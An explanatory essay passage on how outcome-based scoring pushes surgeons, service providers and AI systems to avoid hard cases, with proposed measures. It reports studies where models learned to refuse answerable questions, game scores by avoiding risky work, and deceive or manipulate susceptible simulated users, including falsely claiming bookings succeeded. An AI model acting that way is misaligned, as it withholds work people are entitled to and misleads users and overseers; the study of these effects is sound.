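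Liu and colleagues tested this with records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 81% of the patients in their test data survived at least 90 days. Two standard methods produced plans that gave patients who died only 0.1% and 0.3% of the total weight in the training data. This suggests that the methods were choosing their cases but doesn't prove it, because a plan that saved lives would also give less weight to patients who died.

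Their simulation of brain-tumour treatment is more convincing because they could measure how well each plan worked. On a scale where random treatment scored 0 and the best known plan scored 100, the two standard methods scored about 77, and their estimates were about 16 points too high. The results varied a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues' method, which allows only treatments that doctors had given to similar patients, scored about 96, and its estimate was off by about 1 point.

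They also found that shifting all the rewards by the same amount doesn't solve the problem for the most popular estimates. Checking the plan on a separate set of patients doesn't solve it either if the check uses the same kind of estimate. The system would still have to treat every patient, but a hospital that relied on the estimate could choose a plan that was worse for its sickest patients.

### Keeping the versions with the best scores

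Even if training never rewards a system for choosing its cases, developers may reward it for this when they decide which version to keep. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed an early form of this in systems that can improve their results by changing the cases they later receive. A news site's recommender, for example, might predict clicks more accurately because it models its readers better, or because it has driven away readers who are hard to predict.

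An ordinary recommender learns only from how well it predicted the latest click, so training doesn't reward it for its effect on future readers. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to influence those readers "hidden". To see what might reveal it, they used population-based training, in which developers train many copies of a system at once and regularly replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that has made its future cases easier will tend to score better when copies are compared, so it is more likely to survive.

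They first tested this in a simple game. An agent that made a selfish move gained half a point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. The training counted only the current round, so agents should always have been selfish, and ordinary agents nearly always were. When the researchers trained large populations and kept the best performers, the agents often gave up the immediate gain for the later one. Another learning method also failed the test in three of five runs without any such competition, so avoiding competition between versions isn't a complete safeguard.

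Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site whose readers came back more often if they liked the top story. Keeping the best of 20 recommenders made both the predictions improve and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, the competing ones changed the readership more than ordinary ones with the same accuracy. Because they built the possibility of losing readers into the simulation, it shows what selection can do with that opportunity but not how often it arises on real sites.

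The same logic suggests that a developer choosing between two versions of the support system would prefer the one that declines hard cases, if the developer compared only their scores, 90% and 70%. A business customer comparing two vendors could make the same mistake. This is an inference, because Krueger and colleagues did not study systems that refuse cases. But companies do compare versions by such measures. When Cursor tested an updated Composer on users, it reported that the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. An agent can improve that figure by writing better code or by avoiding risky edits, so the figure is more informative alongside how often the agent edits, which Cursor also tracks.

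Selecting versions by score doesn't always make unmeasured behaviour worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own software over many rounds, keeping changes based on a grade. The grade did not measure reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended task better. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. The rate for an agent designed by people was 39%. The researchers couldn't tell which changes caused the drop.

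### Treating some users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, about problems such as drug use or violence. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some did so when the model encouraged them to give in to temptation.

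Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and to encourage harmful behaviour in their conversations. It still gave almost everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. The result shows that training can teach a system to pick out a small group from subtle cues if treating that group differently raises its reward. This isn't risk selection, because the model couldn't choose its users, but a system would need the same ability to avoid hard cases.

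Another setting comes closer to turning people away. Simulated users wanted to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error, and users tended to give bad ratings if the model told them so. The model often learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on whether the user should make the trip. When Williams and colleagues used another AI system to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, so that they had less reason to complain about not getting a ticket.

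All the users were simulated, and the model was much weaker than current ones. Williams and colleagues found similar problems in the Gemma-2 family, including the 27-billion-parameter version. They expect paid raters to be harder for a model to exploit individually, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

More recent work has looked mainly at what systems say to persuade people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers and voters. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou didn't test whether the models would avoid customers who were hard to persuade.

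How a scoring rule treats people who give up also matters. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping assistant that learned from simulated customers' reactions. Some customers thanked it warmly for trying and left without what they wanted. In three of five runs, the part of the system that judged the reactions mistook a few of these for successes on the first night. Performance in those runs fell almost to zero and never recovered, because at least 96% of what the assistant learned from was failed attempts. The experiment was about misreading feedback, but it suggests that a score that counts every polite departure as a success could reward a system for getting people with hard problems to leave.

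### Does the comparison with surgeons hold?

There is good reason to doubt that surgeons' experience carries over to AI. A surgeon may refuse a dangerous case because one death could damage her career, even if the risk adjustment is fair. That fear has no obvious equivalent in training, which averages over so many cases that one unlucky result has little effect. If the allowance for a case's difficulty is fair, training would favor neither taking nor refusing it. But a vendor that advertises its success rate, or earns money only from successes, might set a high penalty for failure for the same reasons that a surgeon is cautious, and this could train its system to refuse hard cases too.

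Developers also have more control than a health department does. They can require the system to attempt every case, record each refusal and change the reward when something goes wrong. New York's registry had no entry for patients whom surgeons turned away, whereas Cursor could see that Composer had stopped making edits. This control is probably the strongest argument against expecting the same problems, but it depends on developers also looking for avoidance that doesn't look like a refusal in a log, such as a clarifying question or a discouraging remark.

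A system also lacks the commitment that led caseworkers in Corpus Christi to favour the people least likely to find work. Developers can try to instil something similar through training, but further training on outcomes may erode it. Williams and colleagues started with a model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their settings. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and mixing in more safety training did little to prevent this, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. Larger and newer models may retain their earlier training better.

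Developers have the least control over who comes back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a research survey, explains that putting a model into use can change the cases it later receives. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), laboratory experiments suggest that people become less willing to use a language model after seeing it make mistakes. Suppose that the support system attempts all 100 cases, the 30 people whose cases it fails to solve never return, and the other 70 each return with a new problem as difficult as their last. On average, 54 of the new cases will be easy and 16 hard, and the system will solve 55 of the 70. Its success rate will rise from 70% to 79%, although it has not improved and has never declined a case.

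## AI systems that can decline a case or hand it over

Most tests of language models give them no reason to decline a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only help. In one example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

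Telling a model that wrong answers lose points may not make it decline more often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models on school maths, medical questions and graduate-level science. The instructions allowed the models to decline, asked them to maximise their score, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models almost never declined at any penalty, although with a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

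In another experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B declined more often when its confidence was low. With no instructions about when to decline, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 39%. When the researchers told it to answer only above a stated level of confidence, it declined more as that level rose, though it gave its own confidence too little weight. So at least one model could choose which questions to answer without special training, but the 11 models in the other test hardly used the option to decline.

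### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can deliberately train a model to select risks by setting the reward so that declining scores better than a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on factual questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.

The training method, called GRPO, has the model respond to the same question several times and compares each response's score with the group's average. If the group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals score above average and become more likely. If it also contains right answers, these raise the average, and refusing tends to become less likely. The model can therefore learn to decline questions it usually gets wrong, even if nobody has labelled them as hard.

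Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. If that reward is *d*, attempting an answer has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of success is above (1 + d) ÷ 2. The table shows the Llama model's results on test questions for which it could consult retrieved documents.

| Reward for declining | Attempt pays above this chance of success | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
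| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more often as the reward for declining rose, and at first it gave only slightly fewer right answers. The model that received 0 points for declining gave 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one that lost a point, and only about 4 fewer right ones. It declined 84.5% of a set of questions that almost no method could answer.

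Raising the reward to +0.5 removed about 6 more right answers and about 4 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Wei and colleagues call this excessive, and it is if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. But if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the more cautious model is better. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model declines too much from the share of declined questions alone.

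A model can also learn to decline too much even when it isn't rewarded for declining. Wei and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and trained the model to reproduce the labels. On school maths problems, which were outside its training subject, this model declined 91.3% and got only 2.4% right. The original model had got 83.0% right. The model trained with their own method declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

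### How a high penalty can stop a model answering

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on the same kind of maths problem, varying the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point and declining earned 0. Before training, the model declined about 2% of problems and got about 70% right when it answered. At that accuracy, answering every problem would average 0 points, the same as declining, if the penalty were about 2.3 points.

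| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.9, answering every problem would have lost points at the start, yet the model declined only 6% of them. Its accuracy on the problems it answered rose above 75% within 40 rounds of training. Declining the hard problems could have produced that rise by itself. Researchers face the same difficulty in interpreting surgeons' death rates. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this against the runs with the lowest penalty, in which the model declined almost nothing. Accuracy rose in those runs too, from 71% to 79% in one of them, so at least part of the improvement was real.

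The few refusals were also sensible. The model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, but only 1% of the rest.

With a penalty of 9.4, the model's accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, short of the 90% it needed. It then declined almost every problem, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At least some of those were probably worth answering even at that penalty. The model had learned a general habit of declining, which differs from cream-skimming because it declined easy cases too.

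### Why training can spread refusals to easy questions

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. In one of their simulations, a model has a 90% chance of answering half of the questions correctly and a 20% chance for the other half, and a wrong answer costs 4.5 points. The average score depends on what it answers:

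| Questions the model answers | Average points per question |
|---|---|
| All of them | −1.475 |
| None of them | 0 |
| Only the easy half | +0.225 |

The best choice is to answer only the easy half. But training changes parameters that affect the model's behaviour on every question, so heavy losses on the hard questions can also make the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it has little chance to recover. Let σ be its probability of answering a question and *m* the average points it gets by answering. Training changes the internal number that controls σ in proportion to:

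σ × (1 − σ) × m

When the model answers half the time, σ × (1 − σ) is 0.25. When it answers once in 10,000 times, there are too few answers to learn from and the product is about 0.0001, so training hardly changes the model even if answering would earn a higher reward.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Che and colleagues show that the same shrinking factor multiplies this penalty's pull towards the original model, so the pull fades as well. In their simulations with a penalty of 4.5, the trained model ended up answering nothing, even when it had a strong signal of which questions were easy. Its average reward rose towards zero as it answered fewer questions, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

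Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on trivia questions, mixed so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first word had to either begin an answer or be a refusal. On 500 separate questions that it could nearly always answer correctly, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training updates in all three runs. But when the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

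A control experiment removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that the penalties on the hard questions had caused the model to refuse questions it could answer.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten updates. After more than 6,000 updates, its median probability of answering returned to 100%, but the average reached only 65%. There was only one such run, so it doesn't establish that larger models usually recover.

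Some training methods also change the effect of the penalty that the developer chose. Standard GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If seven of eight responses decline, the eighth gets a scaled score of about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9. Once answers are rare, a penalty of 4.5 therefore works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 82% to 50%. A developer who wanted the system to hand over every case with less than an 82% chance of success could get one that attempted many of them.

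Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues point out that those models had a penalty of only 1, and suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on the models' training questions. The second explanation fits the Llama model with retrieved documents, which started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones. It fits the Qwen model without documents less well. On the test questions, that model started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, and after training it declined about two thirds of them but still got 24.9% right. If its training questions were similar, answering everything would have lost points there too, so a loss of points from answering everything isn't enough to cause a collapse.

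We don't know how often this would happen in a commercial system. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in the model's own words, and they used only one family of fairly small models.

### Separating confidence from the decision to decline

Che and colleagues avoided the collapse by making the model answer every question during training. The model also estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and training rewarded both correct answers and accurate estimates. After training, a separate rule withheld answers with low estimates. In three runs with the smaller model, the share of test questions with estimates high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

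This also lets an operator choose a different threshold for each use. Mistakes matter less in a quiz game than in a service that gives advice on medicines, but a model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to answer or decline according to the confidence required in the user's instructions. It notes that in an earlier attempt, the model's behaviour did not change with the required confidence.

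### Whether the model improves before it gives up

A model that avoids hard work also misses practice that might have improved it. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with logic puzzles in which a model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The model got a guaranteed reward for claiming that the statement followed, even without a valid proof. If the statement did not follow, the model could get a larger reward for showing this, but only if a checker accepted its working. The model could therefore avoid the difficult part of the task by taking the guaranteed reward.

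In one set of four runs, the average reward for trying the harder answer was initially 95% of the guaranteed reward for the easy claim. The model at first made the easy claim more often. In all four runs, it later returned to the harder answer on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where that answer was right, because its working had improved enough for the harder answer to bring a higher average reward.

For comparison, another version of the experiment rewarded the harder answer at random, at the model's original success rate, so getting better at the work no longer increased the reward. In all four runs of this version, the model nearly stopped giving the harder answer. The two rewards were the same on average at the start, so the difference in behavior came from whether improvement was rewarded.

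The order of training also mattered. On more difficult puzzles, a model first trained with a high reward for the harder answer still gave it at least 67% of the time after the researchers lowered the reward. When the same model was trained with the lower reward from the start, it gave the harder answer only 4% to 15% of the time at its lowest, and no more than 47% by the end. A developer therefore can't always tell from the current reward whether a system will avoid hard cases, because that may also depend on how good the system was when training with that reward began.

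### How well models predict their own success

To choose cases, a system needs some idea of which ones it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models did not generally make better predictions, although there was a trend in that direction among Anthropic's Claude models.

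The researchers then offered the models paid work. Each model saw nine programming contracts, one at a time, and could accept or decline each one. It gained $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. It could see the results of its earlier contracts when deciding on the next. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the contracts it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

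OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and made roughly no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to decline about half, and its profit rose. It had started to make more use of its existing ability to tell good contracts from bad ones, which had not improved.

A model can earn more by choosing which cases to accept. Suppose it can do five of ten contracts, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts all ten, it makes nothing. If it accepts only the five it rates itself most likely to complete, and it can do four of them, it makes $3, even though its judgement is no better than before.

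Every model's decisions were roughly consistent with its own estimates, once the researchers allowed for risk aversion. Many of the larger models began declining far more contracts after a fairly small fall in confidence. Some therefore seem to have turned down contracts that, by their own estimates, would have made money on average. This resembles the behaviour of surgeons who fear a bad year, but it doesn't show that the models feared anything. A model's stated confidence may also differ from whatever guides its choices.

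The experiment shows that some models will choose their cases when they are penalized for failure, and that their choices can improve a score. It doesn't show how well they could select cases based on hidden risk, because Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models' estimates with a developer's own predictions.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since had several successors. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning in these two experiments, so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chances of success. Current systems may be much better at predicting their own success.

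### Letting agents bid for work

If several systems are available, someone has to decide which one gets each case. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, tested an auction among four AI agents built on models of different sizes. The largest model cost about seven times as much as the smallest for the same amount of text. The researchers used 753 search and programming tasks and measured each task's difficulty by how long it took human experts.

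On tasks that took people up to six seconds, the smallest agent's success rate was 87% of the largest agent's for search and 92% for programming. On the longest tasks, which took people up to an hour, these figures fell to 25% and 17%. If the auction could separate easy tasks from hard ones, sending the easy ones to the smallest agent and the hard ones to the largest would therefore save money without losing much quality.

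In the auction, each agent bids by writing a short plan for the task. The system estimates each bid's cost from the agent's price and the plan's length, and its value partly from the other agents' assessments. It provisionally chooses the bid with the best balance of the two. Cheaper agents can then improve their plans by studying similar past bids, both winning and losing. Finally, the system chooses a winner, and that agent does the task.

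The auction reduced the largest agent's share of the work by 52% and the total cost by 35%, compared with using that agent for everything. The success rate rose by 3.5% on search tasks and 2.7% on programming tasks.

This is matching, and it worked without leaving the hard tasks undone. Every task went to one of the agents, which kept no payment and had no individual success rates to protect. The experiment didn't test a market in which rival companies own the agents and each can decline to bid. In such a market, a company that advertised its agent's success rate would have a reason to bid only for easy tasks, and some hard ones might get no bids.

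### Services that charge for results

Some companies already charge for AI services by outcome. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer said that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Intercom did not charge if a person had to take over.

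This price gives the vendor little reason to decline hard cases, because a failed attempt earns the same as a handover. If an attempt costs the vendor 10 cents to run, it is worth making whenever the chance of being paid is above about 10%. The vendor has more reason to keep a case too long, in the hope that the customer will leave, satisfied or not. The rule can count a customer who has given up as a success, as with the shopping assistant that learned from polite departures.

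A vendor may still want to avoid hard cases to protect the resolution rate it advertises. But it doesn't fully control which conversations its agent receives, because the business that buys the service can choose them. If the business sends only password resets, the agent will have a high resolution rate even if it would handle difficult complaints badly.

Medicare's ACCESS model, announced in December 2025 with a planned start in July 2026, applies payment by results to technology-supported care for long-term illnesses. It covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. Providers can use tools such as apps and monitoring devices, and they receive full payment only if enough patients reach health targets, such as lower blood pressure. Joining is voluntary for providers and patients.

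Measuring patients against their own starting point gives providers some credit for taking very ill people, but providers still have an incentive to select the patients who are much more likely to improve. A provider could aim its advertising at people who are comfortable with apps and likely to take their medicine, much as private Medicare insurers can design their plans to attract members who cost less to cover.

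Chance also affects the starting point. Someone whose blood pressure is usually 140 might measure 155 on the day of enrolment. At the next check it will probably be closer to 140, and the provider will appear to have lowered it by up to 15 points without doing anything. A provider paid for improvement would gain by enrolling people on their worst days.

These are opportunities for selection, but neither the price of a resolution nor the design of ACCESS shows that anyone has used them. None of the experiments on declining involved a commercial service paid by results. To measure selection in such a service, a researcher would have to follow the whole population at risk, including people the service turned away. The closest evidence is Cursor's account of Composer, but Composer's avoidance came from a training reward rather than a contract with customers.

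### When handing a case over is the right choice

A safe system should sometimes decline a case. Wei and colleagues argue that in fields such as law and medicine, a model that answers fewer questions but reliably declines when unsure is more trustworthy than a more accurate one that often makes things up. A system that passes a dangerous case to a competent person does what Codman wanted less able surgeons to do.

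Their results show that the person receiving the cases may need to answer only a small share correctly. Of every 100 questions, the Llama model that earned 0 for declining declined 24 and gave 3.7 fewer right answers than the model trained never to decline. If a person could answer 16% of the declined questions correctly, users would get at least as many right answers overall, with about 20 fewer wrong answers from the model. For the more cautious model, which earned 0.5 for declining, the person would have to answer about 29% correctly. An expert might easily reach either figure.

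This defence of handover depends on the system declining the right cases. Researchers can check this by making a copy of the model attempt the questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did when they found that their model could still answer nearly all of them. Those who study surgeons can't operate on a refused patient just to find out how he would have fared. For work such as answering questions or writing code, the test is easy to run and harms no one. It is harder to use if an attempt has lasting effects, such as giving a patient a drug or moving money.

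A system may also need to hand over a case after starting it, which requires it to judge its chances partway through. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models long programming tasks and asked them after every step how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models were best at telling success from failure in the early steps, when their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. Later, their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail. If an operator had relied on those models to ask for help once they were in trouble, many of the requests would have come too late or not at all.

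## Measures that do not reward avoiding hard cases

New York's exclusion of patients in shock, Britain's higher payments for harder-to-help clients and more accurate risk models each weaken the incentive to avoid some hard cases but not others. A health department or a developer can go further by counting refused cases, or by having someone other than the provider or AI system decide who takes them.

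### Scoring everyone with the condition

A health department could publish the death rate of everyone a hospital admits with a heart attack, whether or not they have angioplasty. Refusing angioplasty to a very ill patient would then not remove him from the figures. In the earlier example of a hospital that stopped performing angioplasty on its ten sickest patients, this broader death rate rose only if the procedure would have helped them. The measure therefore penalises harmful refusals but not a doctor's decision to forgo a futile procedure.

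Shahian and colleagues consider it feasible to score hospitals on all their heart attack patients, because heart attacks are a distinct diagnosis with few subtypes and only three main treatments: angioplasty, bypass surgery and drugs. Many other conditions have vaguer boundaries and more possible treatments. Hospitals also tend to keep good clinical records on people who have a procedure, but not on everyone with the same diagnosis, so analysts can't adjust the broader score for how ill the patients were.

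The broader score is also less sensitive to what any one doctor does. A heart-attack patient's survival depends on the ambulance crew, the emergency department and the ward as well as the cardiologist. In the example, the harmful refusals caused two extra deaths among 100 patients. With 15 expected deaths, chance typically moves the total up or down by three or four, so nobody could detect the harm from one hospital's figures for one year.

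A hospital could improve such a score by diagnosing mild cases more often. If it starts diagnosing heart attacks in 20 more patients with slight heart damage, and one of them dies, its death rate falls from 15% (15 of 100) to 13.3% (16 of 120), although nobody's care has changed. Risk adjustment would remove part of that gain. Hospitals might also transfer patients who are about to die, unless the rules count each patient at the hospital that first admitted them.

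### Reporting hard cases separately

Massachusetts publishes two angioplasty reports a year, one for patients with a severe heart attack or shock and one for everyone else. According to Shahian and colleagues, the death rates in the 2014 reports were 5.04% for the first group and 0.40% for the second. Separate reports compare a hospital's hardest cases with those of other hospitals and show how many such cases each hospital accepts.

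Splitting the patients makes each score less precise. Suppose a hospital performs 500 angioplasties a year, 100 of them on high-risk patients, and its patients die at exactly the Massachusetts rates.

| Report | Patients | Expected deaths | Typical chance variation in O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 100 | 5.0 | ±0.43 |
| Other patients | 400 | 1.6 | ±0.79 |
| Everyone | 500 | 6.6 | ±0.38 |

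The high-risk report covers only a fifth of the patients but is nearly as precise as the combined one, because it includes most of the deaths. The report on the other 400 patients provides very little information, and excluding hard cases altogether would leave only that part. Edward Hannan notes that in 2011 the death rate among New York's angioplasty patients without shock, unstable circulation or a very recent heart attack was only 0.65%, which may be too low to tell good providers from bad ones. Shahian and colleagues suggest publishing separate reports and a combined one.

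Hospitals could exploit the line between the groups by reclassifying patients. A patient with a 2% risk of death is more likely to die than the average patient in the ordinary group but less likely than the average patient in the high-risk group. Moving him to the high-risk group therefore lowers the expected death rate in both. A good risk model for each group would remove that gain, but hospitals could still gain by avoiding patients with hidden risk.

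### Scoring teams over several years

If a surgeon has 2 observed and 2 expected deaths, one more death raises her O/E ratio from 1.0 to 1.5. If the state instead scores her department, where five such surgeons have 10 observed and 10 expected deaths in total, the same death raises the ratio from 1.0 to 1.1. Scoring several years together has a similar effect.

Statisticians describe the benefit with a number called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between providers:

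Reliability = real variation ÷ (real variation + chance variation)

Suppose one year's scores have a reliability of 0.30. Averaging three years cuts the chance variation to a third, so reliability rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70/3), or 0.56, if each surgeon's quality stays the same. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons generally requires a reliability of at least 0.50 before it publishes a measure, which can leave many providers who do too few operations without a score. Shahian and colleagues report that its measure for individual surgeons reaches 0.81 by combining three years of data, five types of operation, and complications as well as deaths.

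Pooling results across years or surgeons makes estimates more precise, but it can hide a recent decline in a surgeon's work after two good years, or a weak surgeon in a strong department. Patients choosing a surgeon also learn less from a department's average.

Pooling surgeons' results by department is a good way to reduce the fear of one bad year, but the p/q rule still applies, with the department's O/E in place of the surgeon's. A department that cares about its score could even adopt a policy of refusing patients whose risk is higher than their records suggest, whereas surgeons deciding individually might have made different choices.

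A shared score may also improve joint decisions. Shahian and colleagues recommend that specialists decide together whether to treat high-risk patients, but they note that doctors who will not be performing the procedure themselves may recommend it too readily, since a death would not count against them. If the whole team shared the score, a death would count against every member. Leivaditis and colleagues favour shared accountability, with clinical experts helping readers interpret the results.

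### Reviewing refusals as well as results

Shahian and colleagues suggest that surgeons' peers could audit every case in which a surgeon turned down a referred patient. They don't set out a procedure, but a useful audit would require recording each referral before the surgeon decides, then recording the reason for any refusal and what happened to the patient. Reviewers should first judge the decision without knowing how the patient fared, because a death can make a reasonable refusal look like a mistake.

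Reviewers will not learn much from the stated reasons for refusals alone, as with the medical notes on New York's shock patients. Comparing refusal rates may be more informative. If one surgeon refuses 30% of patients with a predicted risk above 10%, and her colleagues refuse 10% of similar patients, reviewers have reason to examine her refusals, though her patients may still be sicker in ways the records don't show.

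The main drawback is the time it takes experts. At the heart unit where 12.8% of referred patients had no operation, they would have to review 128 cases for every 1,000 referrals. In Massachusetts, expert panels have been willing to overrule their colleagues. In 2009 the state's panel accepted only 7 of the 26 angioplasty patients whom hospitals asked to exclude from the results as "exceptional risk", and in the 2014 report the share accepted was 18.2%. The panels were judging requests for exclusion rather than refusals to treat, but the judgement is similar. Shahian and colleagues add that such reviews are much harder to organise nationally than within a state.

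A surgeon can avoid an audit of refusals by discouraging referrals. If she tells a cardiologist on the phone that she wouldn't operate on a patient like his, he may never send the referral, and there is no refusal to review. Auditing only refusals could also push surgeons towards hopeless operations, because nobody would question a decision to accept a patient. Reviewers would need to examine some accepted cases too.

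### Assigning cases at random

Providers can't choose their cases if someone else assigns them. The Dutch benefits agency limited job-placement firms' choice by making them bid for groups of clients without knowing who was in them. Random assignment goes further because providers' caseloads then differ only by chance, so their results are comparable even if nobody can measure how hard each case was.

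Random assignment is rarely practical for surgery. Patients want a say in who operates on them, and it would send the hardest cases to weak surgeons as often as to the best ones, removing any benefit from matching patients to surgeons. A hospital could reduce this harm by randomising only among surgeons it considers competent to do the operation.

Developers of AI systems have more freedom. A company could take a random sample of hard support cases, make its system attempt half of them and send the other half to its staff. The system could not avoid the cases assigned to it, and the company would also learn how well its staff handle such cases. The sample has to be fairly large. If the system solves 40% of its cases and the staff solve 30%, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points with 40 cases in each group, which is too large to tell which is better. With 400 in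 each group it is about 3.4 points, which is usually small enough to tell.

Some people in the sample will get the worse option. In this example, the staff would solve about 40 fewer of the 400 cases sent to them than the system would have. That may be acceptable for billing questions but not for medical emergencies. Random assignment also doesn't prevent parking, since a system can still attempt a case badly. If the system can recognise the cases in the sample, training may teach it to treat them differently from the rest.

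### Counting declined cases at what the fallback achieves

For an AI system, the population at risk is every request that arrives. A developer can therefore score the system on all of them, giving it credit for a declined case only if the fallback solves it. The earlier support system solves an average of 54 of its 60 easy cases and 16 of its 40 hard ones. If it declines the hard ones, its score depends on the fallback:

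| Share of declined cases the fallback solves | Score for attempting all 100 | Score for declining the 40 hard cases | Choice that training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 54 + 12 = 66 | Keep the hard cases |
| 60% | 70 | 54 + 24 = 78 | Hand them over |

The system's score is the number of people whose problems are solved, so it can't improve the score by moving failures elsewhere. Attempting a case rather than handing it over improves the expected score only if the system is more likely to succeed than the fallback. The system also has a reason to write a clear handover note, because it shares the credit if the next person succeeds.

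Crediting the system with the actual result of each case it declines is better than crediting it with an average. Suppose 40 hard cases are split evenly between billing disputes and technical faults. Staff solve 90% of the disputes and 30% of the faults, while the system solves 40% of both. If the system gets the average credit of 0.6 for each case it declines, it hands over all 40, and the total solved is 78, including 54 cases that are not hard. If it gets credit for what the staff actually solve, it learns to keep the faults and hand over the disputes, and the total rises to 80, made up of the same 54 cases, 8 faults and 18 disputes.

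The developer may also want to count the cost of staff time. If handing over a case costs 0.3 of the value of a solved case, a 60% chance that the staff will solve it is worth only 0.3 after that cost, and the system should keep a case that it has a 40% chance of solving. The staff may also solve a smaller share of cases as their workload grows. If they solve 60% of 20 cases but only 35% of 40, then 74 cases are solved in total when the system hands over 20 hard cases and 68 when it hands over all 40, which is fewer than if it had kept every case.

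### When the fallback's result is late or unknown

The hardest part of this method is finding out what the fallback achieved. Cursor gets programmers' reactions to Tab within hours, but a staff member may need weeks to settle a complaint. Some customers will give up or take their problem to another company, and the developer may never learn what happened.

Leaving unfinished cases out of the training data would repeat the mistake that taught Composer to make invalid tool calls. Scoring them as zero has the opposite fault and would teach the system to keep cases that the staff would handle better. A developer can instead give provisional credit, based on similar past cases, and correct it when the result arrives. The estimate has to be on the right side of the system's own success rate:

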